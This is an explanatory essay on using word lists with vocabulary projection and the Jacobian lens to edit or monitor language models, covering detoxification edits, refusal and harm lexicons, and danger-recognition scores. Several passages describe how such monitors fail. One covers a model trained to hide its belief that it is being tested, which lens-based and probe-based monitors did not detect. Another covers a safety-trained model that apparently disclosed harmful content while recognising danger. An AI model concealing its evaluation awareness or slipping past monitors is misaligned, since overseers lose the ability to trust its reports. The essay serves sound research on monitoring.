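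These vectors can also change what a model does. The researchers replaced one concept's vector in the residual stream with another's, which brought the answer fitting the new concept into the model's top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials. Random vectors of the same size did this in at most 4.8%.

### One word, many tokens

Common words have the opposite problem, because one word can correspond to several tokens. A token usually includes the space before a word, so "bug" in the middle of a sentence and "bug" at the start of a line are different tokens, each with its own row. Capitalised and plural forms have their own tokens too. He and colleagues subtracted the row for "insect" from the row for "bug" in Qwen3.5-2B and found the tokens whose rows aligned most closely with the difference, in either direction. Ten of the top twelve were other versions of "bug": capitalised, in full capitals, without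 the space, after an underscore, in the plural, or as "buggy". The first tokens related to the software meaning, such as "debug" and "glitch", ranked lower, with about half the alignment of the leading ones.

The same thing happens in the mGPT neuron. Four of its 30 top tokens are "propaganda", "Propaganda", the fragment "propagand" and the beginning of the Russian word for it.

If an editor averages over tokens, "bug" counts eleven times and a rarer word counts once or not at all. A word's weight then depends mostly on how often people write it and in how many forms, and has little to do with how central it is to the concept. This problem especially affects toxicity lists, because people write swear words in capitals and run them together with other words.

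Researchers often avoid the problem by using only one form. For example, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a study of models that process images, limits its candidates to single tokens with a leading space, such as " dog" and " cat".

That is enough for comparing two words in a readout, but after an edit the model may still produce the same insult with a capital letter. It is safer to include every form and let the forms share one word's weight, as with the versions of "Greek".

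### One row for every meaning

Each token has a single unembedding row, whatever the word means in a given text. Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers, the first for animals and the second for betrayal, and the row for "rat" is (1, 1). A text about pest control might produce the vector (3, 0), and a text about a quarrel between former friends might produce (0, 3). "Rat" scores 3 in both, and an edit that removes the direction (1, 1) will affect both texts equally.

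He and colleagues developed a way to separate the meanings. Sparse Readout Prism trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, which lets it write the row of each token $v$ as

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v$$

where $\mu$ is the average row, the $d_i$ are feature directions that many tokens share, $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in this token's row, and $r_v$ is whatever the features fail to explain. Multiplying each part by the model's final vector shows how much each feature adds to the token's score.

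One of their examples is a sentence about a programmer who reproduces a crash and files a report. Where the next word could be "bug", Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features contributed 20.43 to this difference, and the unexplained part contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from features for software defects. In a sentence about a child watching something tiny crawl, features for mosquitoes and bees instead supported "bug".

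To test this more widely, the researchers used sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of an ambiguous word. For each meaning, they chose the eight features whose contributions differed most from those for the word's other meanings. They then assigned each new sentence to the meaning whose eight features contributed most. The figures are balanced accuracies, which weight every meaning equally, however common it is.

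| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per meaning | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Same method with shuffled labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All features | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| The model's full final vector | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

The model therefore has the information needed to tell the meanings apart, but a list of tokens doesn't use it. An editor could list features instead, keeping the one for betrayal and leaving out the one for animals.

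He and colleagues also tried an edit of this kind. They chose features using five profane tokens, subtracted those features from the final vector, and tested the result on other profane tokens. In all 23 cases where Qwen3.5-2B had scored the profane token above an alternative, the edit reversed the order. Lowering the scores of the original five tokens reversed none, because it leaves every other token's score unchanged. With the overall disturbance to the model's predictions held about equal, the features did better than the average of the five tokens' rows on Qwen3.5-2B, by 3.2 to 8.7 percentage points, but worse on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B. An edit based on a short list can thus affect words that aren't on the list, at least within profanity, but features aren't reliably better than rows for this purpose.

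### English lists and other languages

The language of a list matters even when an editor only reads the model without changing it. He and colleagues found that the texts used to compute a Jacobian lens can change which words it shows. They computed one lens from English texts and another from Chinese texts, then applied both to the same internal vectors. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens showed "London" and the Chinese lens showed the Chinese word for London. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses disagreed about the top token on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses computed from different texts in the same language disagreed on 1% to 10%.

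The disagreement is partly superficial. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses' top tokens differed on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both top tokens on 75%. An editor who searches the Chinese lens's output for English words could still conclude that a concept is absent when it appears there in Chinese.

Languages also differ in how much meaning fits into one token. Qwen has a single Chinese token that means "simple in structure". According to *towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens in the j*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the Jacobian lens finds more interesting concepts in Qwen for this reason. A facet that loses most of its words in English may lose fewer in Chinese.

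The best evidence that an edit based on English can carry over to other languages comes from Li and colleagues. They trained models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless English continuations to make the harmless ones more likely. They then had each model continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. The chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

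Besides retraining, the researchers also edited mGPT directly. They used a toxicity detector trained on English comments to find 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons that seemed to contribute to toxic text. Several of these neurons' value vectors raise the probability of words with related meanings in more than one language. Turning the neurons down cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. An English word list that found the same neurons would presumably have a similar effect.

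However, the retraining helped least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, for which mGPT had the least training text. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, which can miss abuse in Hindi. The researchers also did not examine insults specific to one culture, which an English list is most likely to lack.

Newer results on whether edits carry over between languages are mixed. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two editing methods on six models and found that edits made in English mostly failed to carry over to eight other languages. The main exception was one method applied to Qwen2-7B. These edits were meant to make models refuse harmful requests, such as how to hack a cash machine, rather than avoid abusive language. But refusals can carry over too, as in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026),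 where strengthening neurons identified with English reduced harmful responses in several languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the evaluation of such transfer as still immature and warns of a high risk of regressions without careful checks across languages.

These experiments did not start from word lists, so they show only that some models have components shared across languages that an English list might reach. A list can also do harm in a language its author did not consider. "Mist" is a mild curse in German and a kind of weather in English, and if the spelling is one token, both uses share a row. Anyone who wants an edit to work in several languages should collect words from speakers of each language and test the edit in each.

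### A token audit

The editor can publish the list with a short audit that records what happened to each facet. This sample audit covers concealment in the invented example, and its counts of token versions are also invented.

| What to record | Concealment |
|---|---|
| Exact model and tokenizer | Name and version |
| Words on the checked list | 5 |
| Words that are single tokens | 4 |
| Split words and their fragments | obfuscate (ob, fusc, ate) |
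| What the editor did with split words | Dropped |
| Share of the whole list before and after | 24%, then 36% |
| Token versions of each word | hide 7, secret 6, disguise 3, conceal 2 |
| Weight of each word | Equal, divided among its versions |
| Other common meanings | hide (animal skin), secret (a password in computer code) |
| Languages the words come from | English |
| Language of the texts used to compute the lens | English |

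## Turning tokens into a direction or a score

Once the list consists of tokens, the editor has to turn them into something that an edit can act on. Each token already has a direction of its own at every layer. In the notation of Gong and colleagues, slightly adapted, it is

$$d_\ell(v) = J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma\,e_v$$

where $e_v$ is the row for token $v$ in the unembedding matrix and $\Gamma$ is a fixed rescaling that the model applies just before that matrix. $J_\ell^{\top}$ is the Jacobian of the lens run backwards, from the end of the model to layer $\ell$. The product of $d_\ell(v)$ and the residual stream is the token's score under the Jacobian lens, apart from a scale factor that all tokens share.

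A list of forty tokens gives forty such directions. Methods published in 2026 average them, extract their main axes, or leave them separate and count how many tokens appear in a readout. None of these methods is neutral, because each gives the facets of the list different weights.

### Averaging the tokens

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, average the tokens and then edit the model's weights along the result. They treat every column of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in feed-forward blocks, much as earlier work treated value vectors. The first step is to average the rescaled rows of the tokens $\mathcal{T}_c$ that belong to concept $c$:

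$$u_c = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_c|}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}_c} \Gamma\,e_v$$

The method compares $C$ concepts at once, so the second step subtracts the average of all the others:

$$s_c = u_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} u_{c'}$$

This removes whatever the concepts have in common, such as being English nouns. The third step carries the difference back through the later layers with an average Jacobian, $d_c = \bar{J}^{\top} s_c$. The last step edits the chosen columns. To weaken a concept, Cui and colleagues replace each column $w$ with

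$$w' = w - \lambda\,\hat{d}_c\,(\hat{d}_c \cdot w)$$

where $\hat{d}_c$ is $d_c$ rescaled to length 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the column loses its entire component along the concept direction. To strengthen a concept they add a multiple of $\hat{d}_c$ instead, and to swap two concepts they do both.

The four-word model from the start illustrates these steps. Its rows were (2, 1) for "cruel", (1, 2) for "nasty", (0, 0.5) for "table" and (−2, 1) for "kind", and its later layers swapped the two numbers. Here "cruel" and "nasty" are the list, and "table" and "kind" stand for two other concepts. The list average is (1.5, 1.5) and the average of the others is (−1, 0.75). Their difference is (2.5, 0.75), and undoing the swap turns it into (0.75, 2.5). Removing that direction from the neuron's value vector (1, 0.5) leaves about (0.78, −0.23).

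| Token | Score before the edit | Score after the edit | Score if the editor skips the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruel | 2 | 0.31 | −0.25 |
| nasty | 2.5 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| table | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| kind | 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

"Nasty" keeps more than half of its score because the comparison with "kind" has shifted the direction towards "cruel". The comparison concepts are therefore part of the instrument, and an editor who publishes only the target's tokens has described only part of it. A bad choice of comparison concept could remove a facet of the target. For example, if privacy were a comparison concept, with words such as "hide" and "secret", subtracting it from deception would remove much of the concealment facet.

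Cui and colleagues average the rows without first rescaling them to equal length, so a token with a longer row counts for more in the average, regardless of its importance to the concept.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on 21 models and ten factual concepts. Their examples involve countries and academic subjects, and none of the concepts concerns safety. A typical prompt begins "William Herschel's expertise is", which the unedited model continues with "astronomy". They counted only cases where the unedited model gave the right answer, which left 66 of the 210 combinations of model and concept. The best results from editing attention and feed-forward columns together were as follows.

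| Operation | Successes | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening a concept | 61 of 66 | The original answer is absent |
| Strengthening another concept | 28 of 66 | The new answer appears |
| Swapping the two | 23 of 66 | The new answer appears |

Random edits of matching size rarely succeeded, so the direction matters. But the figures are somewhat inflated, because Cui and colleagues chose the edit strength for each model and operation by trying six values on the same ten concepts. The table also gives the best result from eight settings for the number of columns to edit.

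Weakening also succeeds easily, because the model only has to avoid one word. In a published example, a small model originally placed the Grand Mosque of Paris in "the heart of Paris, France". After the edit, it wrote "the heart of Paris" and went on to describe the mosque, which counted as a success. The edit removed the word "France" from the answer, but there is no sign that it removed the model's knowledge of where Paris is.

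A method like this suits factual questions, because the answer to "which country?" is a word on the list. A word list can capture toxicity only in part, and deception hardly at all. The paper does not print its token lists, so readers cannot check what they cover.

Carrying the direction back through the later layers also introduces some error. Cui and colleagues made small changes to individual columns and compared the actual changes in token scores with the predicted ones in 720 cases. The prediction got the sign right for 98.0% of tokens, but on average only 40.7% of the 64 tokens predicted to change most were among the 64 that did. This overlap rose from 21.4% in the earliest layers they sampled to 67.2% in the latest, so a concept direction for an early layer is a rough guide to which words an edit will affect most.

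### How many words an average needs

The average of a word list follows the same mathematics as the total score on a questionnaire. If the words are a random sample from a domain, we can therefore calculate how good a direction a list of a given length can produce.

Suppose each word's direction is a vector of length 1, and the cosine between two different words in the domain is $r$ on average. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.) Let $m$ be the average of these vectors over the whole domain, including words that nobody listed. The dot product of two independently drawn words averages $m \cdot m$, and that average is also $r$, so the length of $m$ is $\sqrt{r}$.

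Now take the average $\bar{x}$ of $k$ words. Its product with $m$ is $r$ on average. Its squared length contains $k$ products of a word with itself, each equal to 1, and $k(k-1)$ products of different words, which average $r$:

$$|\bar{x}|^2 \approx \frac{k + k(k-1)r}{k^2} = \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The cosine between the list average and the centre of the domain is their product divided by both lengths:

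$$\cos(\bar{x}, m) \approx \frac{r}{\sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}} = \sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

The fraction under the last square root is the standard formula for the reliability of a test with $k$ questions, where $r$ is the average correlation between questions. In psychometrics, the square root of this reliability is the expected correlation between scores on the test and scores on the whole domain.

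| Words on the list | Cosine with the domain centre if r = 0.2 | If r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

If the words of a concept point in fairly similar directions, ten of them produce a direction close to the one that thousands would produce. Defending a short list by comparing it to a thermometer relies on something like this. An editor can measure $r$ directly by computing the cosines between the listed tokens in the model to be edited. Duplicates such as "Greek" and "greek" inflate the result, so each word should count only once.

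However, the domain in the formula is the one the words actually came from. If an editor draws every word from profanity, the average approaches the centre of profanity, and the formula does not measure how far that centre is from toxicity.

### A concept with two facets

This example uses invented numbers to show how large the difference can be. Suppose a concept has two equally important facets, such as swearing and veiled threats, or lying and concealment. Words within a facet have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each other, and words from different facets have a cosine similarity of 0.02.

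Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the centres of the facets. By the reasoning above, each has a squared length of 0.2, and their product is 0.02. The centre of the concept lies halfway between them and has a squared length of

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.2 + 2 \times 0.02}{4} = 0.11$$

An endless list drawn from the first facet converges on $m_1$. Its product with the concept's centre is (0.2 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.11, which gives a cosine of

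$$\frac{0.11}{\sqrt{0.2}\,\sqrt{0.11}} \approx 0.74$$

Its cosine with the missed facet is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.10. Lists of other sizes follow from the same arithmetic.

| List | Cosine with the first facet | With the second facet | With the whole concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words from the first facet | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| 20 words from the first facet | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Endless words from the first facet | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
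| 20 from the first, 5 from the second | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 5 from each | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 10 from each | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Endless words from each | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Five words from each facet of a concept represent it better than a much longer list from a single facet. Adding more words from that facet reduces the noise from the quirks of individual words, but not the bias from leaving out the other facets.

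Removing a direction from a vector reduces the vector's squared length by a fraction equal to the squared cosine between the two, so the gap between the facets is wider in an edit than in the cosines. Removing the direction given by an endless one-facet list takes away 100% of the squared length of the first facet's centre and 1% of the second's.

A common consistency check would favour the wrong list because that list is narrower. The editor could split twenty words into two halves at random, average each half, and compare the averages. The two averages have a cosine of 0.71 when all twenty words come from the first facet, but only 0.58 when ten words come from each facet and are split evenly between the halves.

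In the last row of the table, even a perfect average has a cosine of just 0.74 with each facet, so removing it leaves about 45% of the squared length of each facet's centre. When facets are nearly unrelated, no single direction can represent the whole concept, and the editor would do better to build one direction per facet and edit along all of them. Editing along more directions increases the risk of damaging the model's other abilities, but the written description at least gives a reason for each one.

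It is unclear how realistic the illustration is, because nobody seems to have published the cosines between the facets of toxicity or deception in a current model. If they were close to the cosines within facets, the problem would mostly disappear, and a list of insults could be used to find the direction for threats. The editor can measure these cosines before making any edit, but only for facets that have words on the list.

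### Taking the main axes

Another alternative to a single average is to look for several axes. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) do this in *J-Anchor* for two lists, one for refusal and one for harmfulness, as part of a defence that monitors and adjusts a model's internal state while it writes.

The refusal list contains eight English entries, including "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and "decline", plus several Chinese ones. The harmfulness list includes "illegal", "unethical", "dangerous", "inappropriate" and "wrong", along with Chinese words and Russian stems. Yang and colleagues take each word as written and capitalized, with and without a leading space, and keep the forms that are single tokens. They also add every token that begins with certain stems, such as "apolog". For "can't" they keep only the last fragment, which in many tokenizers is also the end of "don't" and "isn't".

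They then build the axes as follows:

1. Subtract the average row of the entire vocabulary from each listed token's row. This plays the same part as the subtraction in DV-Lens, but it does not depend on which other concepts the editor happened to choose.
2. Multiply each result by $J_\ell^{\top}$, which gives one direction per token at layer $\ell$.
3. Put these directions side by side as the columns of a matrix and take its singular value decomposition.
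4. For refusal, keep as many axes as it takes to account for 90% of the total. For harmfulness, keep the first.
5. Flip any axis that points away from the average of the list.

The singular value decomposition first finds the axis that the columns line up with best, meaning the one that maximizes the sum of their squared projections onto it. That sum is the square of the first singular value. The decomposition then repeats this for axes at right angles to all the earlier ones, until the axes account for all of the columns. The 90% in the fourth step is a share of the sum of the squared singular values.

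The first axis usually lies near the list average, but it handles an unbalanced list worse. The decomposition chooses the axis with the largest sum of squared products with the token vectors, so it favours the facet with the most tokens or the longest vectors. In the illustration above, for the list with twenty words from one facet and five from the other, the average has a cosine of 0.30 with the smaller facet and 0.79 with the whole concept. For the first axis, these fall to 0.12 and 0.70. Balance therefore matters especially when an editor keeps only the first axis, as Yang and colleagues do for harmfulness. Their rule of including every form that has its own token makes balance harder to achieve, because common words have the most forms.

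Keeping more axes can recover the smaller facet, but the 90% rule may keep more than the editor wants. With ten words from each facet and the cosines from the illustration, the first two axes account for 28% of the total, and reaching 90% takes eighteen axes. Sixteen of those reflect peculiarities of individual words. An edit along all eighteen would remove nearly everything the twenty words represent, including their unrelated meanings.

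The later axes are also harder to interpret. For the balanced list, the second axis runs from one facet to the other, so a high score means more of the first facet and less of the second. The fifth step is meant to make a positive score mean "more of the concept", but this axis is at right angles to the list average, so in practice chance differences between the words would decide which way it points. Real lists for refusal may well be tighter than this and so need fewer axes. Yang and colleagues let the number of axes vary by layer, and an editor who borrows the method should publish the number used for each layer.

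### Counting listed tokens

An editor who wants to read a model's state without changing it yet can count tokens instead of computing a direction. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) does this with a protocol called JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), which is meant to show whether a model recognises a dangerous request before it writes anything.

JADR runs the request through the model and stops at the last position before the response. At every layer it applies the Jacobian lens, lists the 100 highest-scoring tokens, and counts how many belong to a lexicon. Adding up the counts for all the layers gives the request's score. A second version gives more weight to tokens near the top. A listed token at rank $r$ adds

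$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

which is 1 for the first token, 0.5 for the third and about 0.15 for the hundredth. If three listed tokens occupy those ranks, the plain count is 3 and the weighted count is 1.65.

There are six lexicons, in English, Chinese and Russian.

| Lexicon | Words | Typical English entries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 170 | unsafe, cannot, illegal, dangerous, apologize |
| Compliance | 47 | sure, here, step, guide, provide, instruction |
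| Evasion | 49 | bypass, hidden, conceal, loophole |
| Softening | 16 | however, although, instead |
| Hedging | 22 | usually, possible, maybe |
| Harm | 84 | weapon, malware, poison, explosive |

Prosvirnin and colleagues fixed the lexicons before the evaluation, but included only token forms they had seen in the readouts of the models they were evaluating. The lists are therefore partly circular, because they were drawn in part from those readouts.

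They compared the counts for 313 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with the counts for 320 harmless requests that sound alarming. The harmless set is a sensible choice because a lexicon that only detects alarming words would find them in both sets. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden request has a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the count separates the two sets no better than chance.

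The experiments covered six models, including two modified versions of Qwen3-4B. One had its refusal direction removed, and the other, SafeRL, received extra safety training. A separate program graded the responses for harmfulness, and a pattern-matching check searched the start of each response for stock refusal phrases.

| Model | Safety AUC | Compliance AUC | Harm AUC | Dangerous requests given a harmful response | Refusals found |
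|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.662 | 0.814 | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.242 | 0.733 | 6.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.497 | 0.610 | 4.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.597 | 0.381 | 20.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, SafeRL | 0.976 | 0.503 | 0.493 | 34.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.838 | 0.526 | 90.4% | 0% |

The safety lexicon separates the two kinds of request almost perfectly in four models and fairly well in the smallest. It barely separates them in the model without a refusal direction, which is also the one that answers most dangerous requests. These results are impressive for a method that needs one pass through the model and no generated text.

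### What the counts respond to

It is less clear that the safety lexicon measures recognition of danger. It combines words that judge the request, such as "illegal" and "dangerous", with words that prepare a refusal, such as "cannot" and "apologize". Prosvirnin and colleagues cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. We would therefore expect removing a model's refusal direction to make the refusal words vanish from its readouts, even if it recognises danger as well as before. The average safety count on dangerous requests fell from 442 in the original Qwen3-4B to 18.5 in the modified one, but a single total doesn't show which group of words disappeared. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that the modified model's safety is broken at the level of representation. They may be right, but showing it would require separate scores for the two groups.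 Yang and colleagues kept a similar set of words in separate lists.

The compliance lexicon has a more obvious fault: its words were more common on dangerous requests than on harmless ones, even though Gemma refused 95.8% of the dangerous requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute this to polite refusals. A model that is about to write that it cannot provide instructions, but here is a safer option, is likely to produce "provide", "instructions" and "here", which all resemble entries in the lexicon. This is construct-irrelevant variance, and a panel of judges would probably have missed it.

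This matters for Prosvirnin and colleagues' conclusion that growing compliance with dangerous requests is the main vulnerability of compressed models. They tested versions of the models that store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Compression to 8 bits changed the safety AUC by at most 0.011. At 4 bits it fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B and rose from 0.593 to 0.679 in the model whose refusal direction had been removed, perhaps because the rounding partly undid the removal. In the three ordinary Qwen models, the compliance AUC rose by 0.038 to 0.048 at 4 bits, but the share of harmful responses fell slightly in two of them and stayed the same in the third. Detected refusals rose slightly in all three. A small increase in polite refusals would explain all three results. Prosvirnin and colleagues do warn that a change in the style of refusal could affect the compliance score.

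Phrases can fail in the same way as words. The refusal check found no refusals from SafeRL, just as it found none from the model that had lost its refusal direction. According to Prosvirnin and colleagues, SafeRL answered every dangerous request by first pointing out that it was illegal and then offering an alternative. Its training had penalised unnecessary refusals, so it had stopped using the phrases that the check looked for. They are less certain why the grader marked 34.5% of its responses as harmful. In one place they suggest that the grader mistook long, safe answers for harmful ones, and in another that the model recognises danger but discloses harmful information anyway.

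The evasion lexicon includes "hidden" and "conceal", which would also be natural entries for concealment in a deception list. The lexicon separated dangerous from harmless requests moderately well in SafeRL and Qwen3-8B (AUC 0.83 in both), but none of the requests had to involve the model deceiving its user. A deception monitor that used those words could therefore raise an alarm whenever a user asked how to hide something.

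Prosvirnin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The lexicons contain only single tokens, so they miss phrases, and JADR underestimates recognition that a model expresses without any listed word. The scores are correlational, so showing that a layer causes refusals would require an intervention. Six models from two families are too few to justify a universal threshold for a safe score, and applying the protocol to a new architecture requires rechecking its settings.

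### Whether ranking makes the lexicon matter less

Prosvirnin and colleagues accept that their raw counts depend on the lexicon, but argue that the AUC is robust to lexicon changes because it uses only the order of the counts. They do not report a test with an altered lexicon.

Adding a word to a lexicon can change the AUC because a new word rarely affects every request alike. If a longer lexicon doubled every count, the order of the requests would stay the same and so would the AUC. But suppose two dangerous requests score 5 and 3, and two harmless ones score 2 and 1. Every dangerous request scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. Adding a word that appears four times for the first harmless request and never for the others raises that request's score to 6, above both dangerous ones, and the AUC falls to 0.5.

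The likelihood that adding a token to the lexicon would change the order of the scores depends on the gap between them. A token can appear only once among the top 100 at each layer, so adding one can raise a request's score by at most the number of layers, which is 35 for Qwen3-8B. That model's average safety count is 487 for dangerous requests and 50 for harmless ones. Even several more tokens would hardly change the order, so the claim of robustness is probably correct for this model. In the model without a refusal direction, the averages are 18.5 and 19.1, and one well-placed token could change the result completely. The compliance counts of Qwen3-4B, at 93.5 and 102.1, are nearly as fragile. The rank-based score is therefore least robust in borderline cases, where someone would want a screening test.

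Other settings also affect the model without a refusal direction more than Qwen3-8B. Switching from plain to weighted counts raises its safety AUC from 0.593 to 0.635 but leaves that of Qwen3-8B at 0.979. Reading five tokens per layer instead of 200 lowers the AUC of the best layer from 0.790 to 0.559 in the model without a refusal direction and from 0.985 to 0.955 in Qwen3-8B.

A bigger change to the lexicon can reorder the models. A lexicon for measuring danger recognition could reasonably have started with words for dangerous things, which is roughly what the harm lexicon contains. By the harm AUC, Gemma ranks well above the other models, the model without a refusal direction ranks above the one with extra safety training, and Qwen3-1.7B responds more strongly to the harmless requests than to the dangerous ones. This shows that ranking the counts can't make up for a poor choice of facet.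 It doesn't show that either lexicon is wrong, since Prosvirnin and colleagues intended the two to measure different things. They also argue that the wider a lexicon already is, the less a careful extension changes it. That is true in the sense that the twentieth word from one facet changes the average less than the second did.

A count can also be low because the list is missing words. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as true. To check whether it privately considered the statements false, they measured how strongly "false", "wrong", "incorrect", "mistaken" and similar English and Chinese words surfaced in the Jacobian lens while the model answered. The words surfaced clearly in the original model and hardly at all in the trained one. The result for the original model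 shows that the list can detect disbelief. But the list might well have shown the same drop if training had only changed the words in which the model registers disbelief, for example to "fictional" or "supposedly". Sutradhar and Roger also use the direction for "wrong" as a sign that a model considers a statement false, while Yang and colleagues use the same direction as a sign that a request is harmful.

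High AUCs can also partly reflect how researchers chose the texts. JADR compares requests from different benchmarks, so any consistent difference in topic or style could help separate them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) set up a harder test in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention that belief in its reasoning. The sign labelled the model's own state on each occasion, which the source of a prompt can't do.

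They then built 22 scores from lists of tokens for evaluation, ordinary use and unrelated control topics. Each score added up the probability that the Jacobian lens gave to the listed tokens, and some versions subtracted the result for either the control tokens or ordinary use. No score recovered the label reliably. The lists may not be the cause, since ten classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors did no better, and neither did a second model trained to answer questions about such vectors. The label is also flawed, because the model had learned it from artificial documents. Still, subtracting control words, one of the better ideas for cleaning up a list, was not enough to make these scores reliable.

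## What toxic word lists find inside a model

Vocabulary projection turns a neuron's value vector into a list of words, so an editor who wants a less toxic model can look for neurons that promote insults. Early work on a small model suggested that a few of these neurons matter a great deal. In later experiments on larger models, they explained little of what safety training changes, although words were useful in other ways.

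### Choosing neurons by their top words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, first tested whether these projections are meaningful. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of sampled value vectors for patterns shared by at least four tokens. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, they connected 37% of the tokens with a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. The projections therefore carry information, but the students found no pattern for most of the top tokens.

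The researchers also found that feed-forward blocks mostly work by raising the scores of suitable words, and rarely by lowering others. To reduce toxicity, they therefore activated harmless neurons instead of changing the toxic ones. They searched the value vectors' top tokens for words such as "safe" and "peace", which took less than five minutes. From the words alone, they picked ten vectors whose top tokens looked coherent, and fixed the activations of those neurons at a high value. The ten neurons are about 0.01% of the 98,304 in the 24-layer version of GPT-2.

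Geva and colleagues then gave the model 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic continuations. For comparison, they tried a filter that stops the model from completing any word on a ban list. The table shows the percentage of continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5.

| Attribute | Unedited | Ten harmless neurons switched on | Ban list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 58.5% | 30.8% | 46.9% |
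| Severe toxicity | 49.2% | 24.8% | 32.4% |
| Profanity | 52.5% | 27.9% | 32.3% |
| Sexually explicit | 34.1% | 20.4% | 21.9% |
| Identity attack | 16.8% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| Threat | 16.4% | 6.0% | 16.3% |

The ban list cut profanity by 38% and threats by less than 1%, which is what we would expect from a list that covers some facets and misses others. The ten neurons cut threats by 63%, more than any other attribute, although nobody had chosen them with threats in mind. Words can evidently lead an editor to neurons whose effect goes well beyond those words, perhaps because a model that is busy thanking and reassuring people has less occasion to threaten them. The cost was a rise in perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.)

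Promoting inoffensive words wasn't enough to reduce toxicity much. The researchers scored the top tokens with Perspective and drew ten neurons at random from those with very low toxicity scores, but toxicity fell by only 10%. The ten hand-picked neurons are all in the last ten of the model's 24 layers.

### Choosing neurons with labelled comments

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, started from labelled examples instead of words. They used 561,808 comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic to train and test a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. The input was the last-layer residual stream of the same GPT-2 model, averaged over each comment, and the probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. Such a probe amounts to a single direction, and the researchers selected the 128 value vectors with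 the highest cosine similarity to it.

The researchers made that choice without looking at any words. They read the top tokens afterwards and took them as confirmation. The examples they published include swear words, sexual terms, insults such as "idiots" and "coward", and disapproving words such as "hypocritical", but none of the examples consists of words for threats.

Although the probe's labels came from whole comments, it may still favour neurons that promote toxic words. In the last layer, the residual stream holds the model's prediction of the next token, so a direction found there is likely to resemble the unembedding rows of toxic tokens. The probe's top tokens are almost all offensive words. An editor who compares neurons in earlier layers with the probe's direction is therefore testing whether they push the model towards toxic output.

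These directions affect what the model writes. On 1,199 prompts, subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's value vector lowered it to 0.305.

Lee and colleagues then examined what safety training does to the toxic neurons. They trained the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred continuation in each pair more likely while keeping the model close to its original state. After training, the toxicity score was 0.208, but the toxic value vectors had hardly changed. The training had instead shifted the residual stream slightly, so that it activated the toxic neurons less. When the researchers multiplied the input patterns of just seven of these neurons by ten, making them respond more strongly, the score went back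 up to 0.458.

This suggested that safety training leaves a small set of toxic neurons in place and merely avoids triggering them. If so, an editor might be able to find those neurons by the words associated with them and delete them. But the experiment may have made this look more feasible than it was, because the toxic continuations in the training pairs came from GPT-2, steered by the same probe that had selected the neurons. The training data and the neurons therefore shared one definition of toxicity.

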